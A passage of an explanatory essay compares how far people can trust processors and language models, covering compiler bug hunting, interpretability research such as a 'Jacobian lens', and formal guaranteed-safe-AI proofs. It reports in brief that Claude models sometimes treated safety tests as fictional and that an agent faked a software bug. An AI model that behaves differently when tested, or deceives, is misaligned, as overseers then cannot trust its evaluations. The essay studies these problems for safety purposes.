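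Li and colleagues tried five leading test tools on known bugs of this kind. Together the tools found 33.8 per cent of the bugs, but none of those that arise when the compiler first works out what the program does. The researchers then had a language model rewrite existing tests to include patterns they had seen in past bugs. The rewritten tests found 23 new bugs, and how many remain is unknown. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority.

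The study is less informative about bugs that nobody can explain, because Li and colleagues left those out. Of the 126 confirmed bugs that remained after removing duplicates, they dropped only ten because the reports lacked a clear cause or a fix, but they had already limited their search to closed reports, where an explanation is more likely. Errors that depend on earlier runs don't seem peculiar to PyTorch. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) describes a search of public reports for four frameworks, including Google's JAX and TensorFlow, that found 135 candidates before filtering.

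AI libraries have no specification as definite as an ISA to test against. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that what counts as a correct result varies with the function, the data and the context, so no single check can catch every silent bug. Testers can run a program with and without the compiler and compare the results. But the two versions may round differently, so a small discrepancy could be harmless or a sign of a bug.

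### "We don't fully understand processors either"

No one person knows a whole processor, and in that sense nobody fully understands one, yet everyone relies on processors. People sometimes use this to defend the use of AI models. Whether that argument works depends on why processors deserve trust.

| | Processor | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The ISA fixes the result of each instruction | Written principles, but no rule that gives the right answer to most requests |
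| Designed parts | Engineers choose what each block is for | Engineers choose the overall structure; training sets the weights |
| Design records | RTL, documents and people who can explain them | Training code, data and checkpoints, but no reason for any weight |
| Access to internals | Difficult in finished silicon, and divided among companies | The developer can read and change every number |
| Repeatability | Copies differ slightly and age | Copies are identical, and outputs repeat if the software is deterministic |
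| Proof of parts | Dividers, execution clusters, small whole cores | Narrow properties, mostly of small networks |

A trained model is easier than a chip to access and to test repeatedly. Its developer can stop it at any step, inspect every intermediate number, change one and run it again. No outside manufacturer keeps part of the process secret, as foundries do with chips. But the 6502 experiment showed that people can have complete access to a machine's workings and still be unable to explain them.

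Having an exact specification matters more. Before engineers design an adder, they can say what a + b must be for every pair of 64-bit numbers. Nobody can define the correct response to "summarise this contract fairly" that exactly. Anthropic has a written constitution for Claude, and people can judge answers by it, but they can't use it to compute the correct answer and compare. A team can therefore show that a chip does much of what its specification requires, but it has no equally exact specification for most of what a language model does.

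The parts of a trained network are also less useful for explaining how it works than the parts of a chip, such as adders, which engineers include for a known purpose. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons, the smallest units of a network, often respond to several unrelated things. So do attention heads, larger units that move information between positions in a text. Some concepts may be spread over several layers.

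Training can also produce methods that an engineer would not expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, roughly by treating numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240. They add up to 450 degrees, which is 90 after a full turn, or 3 o'clock, the answer to 7 + 8 on such a clock. The method is correct and easy to follow once explained, but researchers had to work it out after training, whereas the design of a chip's adder is in the company's files.

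Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks, though most of these proofs cover little. One technique calculates the range in which each number in the network must lie. If a unit computes 2x − 3y, with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, the result must lie between 0 and 1. By repeating this layer by layer, researchers can sometimes prove that no small change to a picture will alter a classifier's answer. The ranges tend to widen with each layer because the technique ignores how a unit's inputs depend on each other, and in a large network they may become wide enough to include almost any output. Even a successful proof wouldn't show that the classifier's original answer was right.

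So the argument is right that people can trust things no one person understands. But it doesn't show that a model deserves as much trust as a processor, because much of the trust in processors comes from specifications and checks that models mostly lack. The main remaining reason to trust a model is its track record. Millions of people use language models every day, and a model that has answered a certain type of question well a million times will probably answer the next one well too.

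That is reasonable for ordinary use, but a track record is weaker evidence about rare or deliberately chosen inputs, just as ordinary divisions seldom exposed the Pentium's error. Models may also behave differently under test, a problem that chip testers rarely face. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that Claude models sometimes represented a safety test internally as "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these representations, the models could show harmful tendencies that the test had not revealed. A hidden trojan could make a processor behave differently under test, but a model can acquire such behaviour without anyone intending it.

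### Is this lack of understanding unprecedented?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called our ignorance of how AI models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He argues that an ordinary program does something because a person programmed it to, while AI models are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth but don't determine the structure that results.

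Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and farmers bred crops long before anyone knew about genes. In a footnote, Amodei himself lists economies and cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple rules) among the artificial systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. No single person understood Bucciarelli's telephone system, either.

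Engineers had designed every part of the telephone system, so someone could have explained each one. Aspirin is a closer match to language models, because people relied on it without knowing how it worked. But aspirin has only a few uses, and doctors could measure its benefits and side effects in many similar patients. A language model can write programs, give medical advice and operate other software, and its developer may replace it within months. Amodei's contrast is therefore sound for processors and ordinary software, but weaker for technology in general. The combination of so little understanding with such a wide range of uses seems new.

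Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic sells AI models and hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage. But admitting that a company doesn't understand its own product isn't good advertising. Sharkey and colleagues, who come from many institutions, also write that developers in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms behind their models' abilities.

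### What interpretability can explain

Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal. If it fails, they must revise it or divide the network differently.

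Since single neurons are poor units of analysis, researchers look for features, which are combinations of neurons that stand for one concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, those features covered at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts. Researchers have also traced some groups of features that work together. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin.

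Gurnee and colleagues look for words that a model is ready to use but has not written. At each position in a text, a model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, which its layers modify one after another. The final version determines the next token. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to each number in an intermediate layer would change the final numbers at that position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

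J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in intermediate activation)

If raising one intermediate number by 0.01 raises a final number by 0.02 on average, the corresponding entry in the table J is 2. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

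For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the phrase nor the answer. When another Claude model processed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then the answer, 49, in successive layers.

### How researchers test these explanations

A word can appear in the lens without influencing the answer, just as some transistors in the 6502 switched in step with the screen's brightness without controlling it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activations changed the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, the answer changed as predicted in 70 per cent of trials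 on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect, on average, about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also identified the unspoken concepts by a separate method and divided each pattern into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the part visible to the lens. This is good evidence that the lens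 finds something the model uses to reach its answers.

Other results were weaker. In a test of 16 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or main language, swapping one concept for another gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. The swaps worked especially badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may test for the wrong patterns.

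Interpretability researchers can also test their methods by planting a problem in a model, as the organisers of Hack@DAC planted bugs in chip designs. In an exercise Amodei describes, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others looked for it. More than one found it, in some cases with the help of interpretability tools. When Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". As with planted chip bugs, success shows that a method can find the kind of problem someone thought to plant.

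In another experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on principles such as honesty whenever someone interrupted it. The model then became more honest even without interruptions. In cases where an AI agent had faked a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's score did not change. In a second test, which involved deceptive job instructions, suppressing the patterns undid only part of the improvement, so something the researchers had not identified must also have contributed.

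Anthropic did most of the work, on its own models, but invited outside comments, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. On some questions, however, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the simpler explanation remains possible for those questions. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what to investigate, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

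He also notes that it finds the variables in a model's calculation without showing how the model computes them. An engineer who could read a processor's registers would see 21 become 42, but would not learn how the multiplier works. Researchers cannot rely on asking the model either. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used.

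According to Anthropic, most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, also doesn't involve the patterns that the lens can find. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish, but when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that watching these patterns is enough to catch a dangerous model. A harmful habit might become as automatic as grammar, or depend on an idea that has no one-word name.

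Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By mid-2026, researchers could explain some of the steps a model took to reach some answers, and check those explanations by experiment. They had no complete list of a large model's mechanisms, so they couldn't use interpretability to show that a model would do nothing beyond what they had explained.

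### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2024, called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification under that model. The proof can sometimes cover a simple safeguard around the AI instead of the AI itself.

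Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a data centre, and the temperature must stay below 35 degrees. In the world model, the temperature never rises by more than 2 degrees a minute, and full cooling takes effect within a minute. A small program takes over from the AI and starts full cooling as soon as the temperature reaches 32 degrees. The temperature can then reach at most 32 + 2 = 34 degrees, whatever the AI does, and engineers can check this without understanding any of the AI's weights.

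But the proof depends on the figure of 2 degrees, so it no longer applies if a fire heats the room faster. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes more generally that a formal guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to include how those people respond, and the specification would have to define harms such as deception precisely enough for a computer to check. Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can write such a model or specification, and experience with chips gives them some support. An SoC is far simpler than a society, yet engineers struggle to specify everything a single SoC must never do.

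Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete or exact. In the cooling example, a cautious upper limit was enough, and engineers could choose a more cautious one. This reply is most convincing for machines with a few measurable dangers, and much less convincing for a general assistant, since nobody knows a safe upper limit on the harm a reader might do with a paragraph of text.

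A more modest reply is to prove things about the software around the AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists AI-written code and the measures that contain an AI system as possible subjects of proof, but says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make such proofs practical for many programs, since the obstacles have been slow work and a shortage of engineers who know how to write them. Proofs about the surrounding software seem the most promising part of the proposal, because it is much easier to define whether a program can read a certain file than whether an answer is harmful.

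Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about the hardware. A proof that an AI agent can never read a secret key usually assumes that the processor enforces memory protection and doesn't leak the key through timing. The Spectre attacks showed that processors can leak secrets this way.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues on mathematical grounds that any sound proof system will fail to certify some safe AI systems, however much computing power is available, because they contain more information than the proof system can handle. This rules out a universal safety checker, but not proofs about particular systems. Chip designers can choose an adder they know how to verify, such as a chain of one-bit cells, so they don't need a method that can verify every conceivable adder. AI developers could in principle make similar choices, but so far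 the most capable models are not built that way.

### Circuits designed by AI

Chips may become more like trained models as AI takes over more of their design. In early 2025, news outlets reported that Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and researchers in India had used AI to design parts of wireless chips. Engineers usually assemble such circuits from familiar shapes whose effects they can calculate. The Princeton software starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a pattern of metal that produces it. The results look random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them.

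An engineer can still check such a part. The laws of electromagnetism are well known, so a simulator can predict how signals of each frequency will pass through the metal, and instruments can measure the finished chip. The part has no memory and does only one job, so a good specification and thorough measurement can largely make up for the lack of a human reason for its shape.

A processor written by a language model would be harder to check, although its RTL would look more familiar. Engineers could read the code, run the usual tests and try to prove that each instruction follows the ISA, and a valid proof would establish as much as one for a human design. But they would have no designer to ask why a buffer has twelve entries or why two signals must never be active together. Intel's engineers needed such design knowledge to find their 800-part invariant. Without it, engineers would have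 to work out the reasons from the code, and might not be able to tell an odd but necessary circuit from a mistake or a hidden function.
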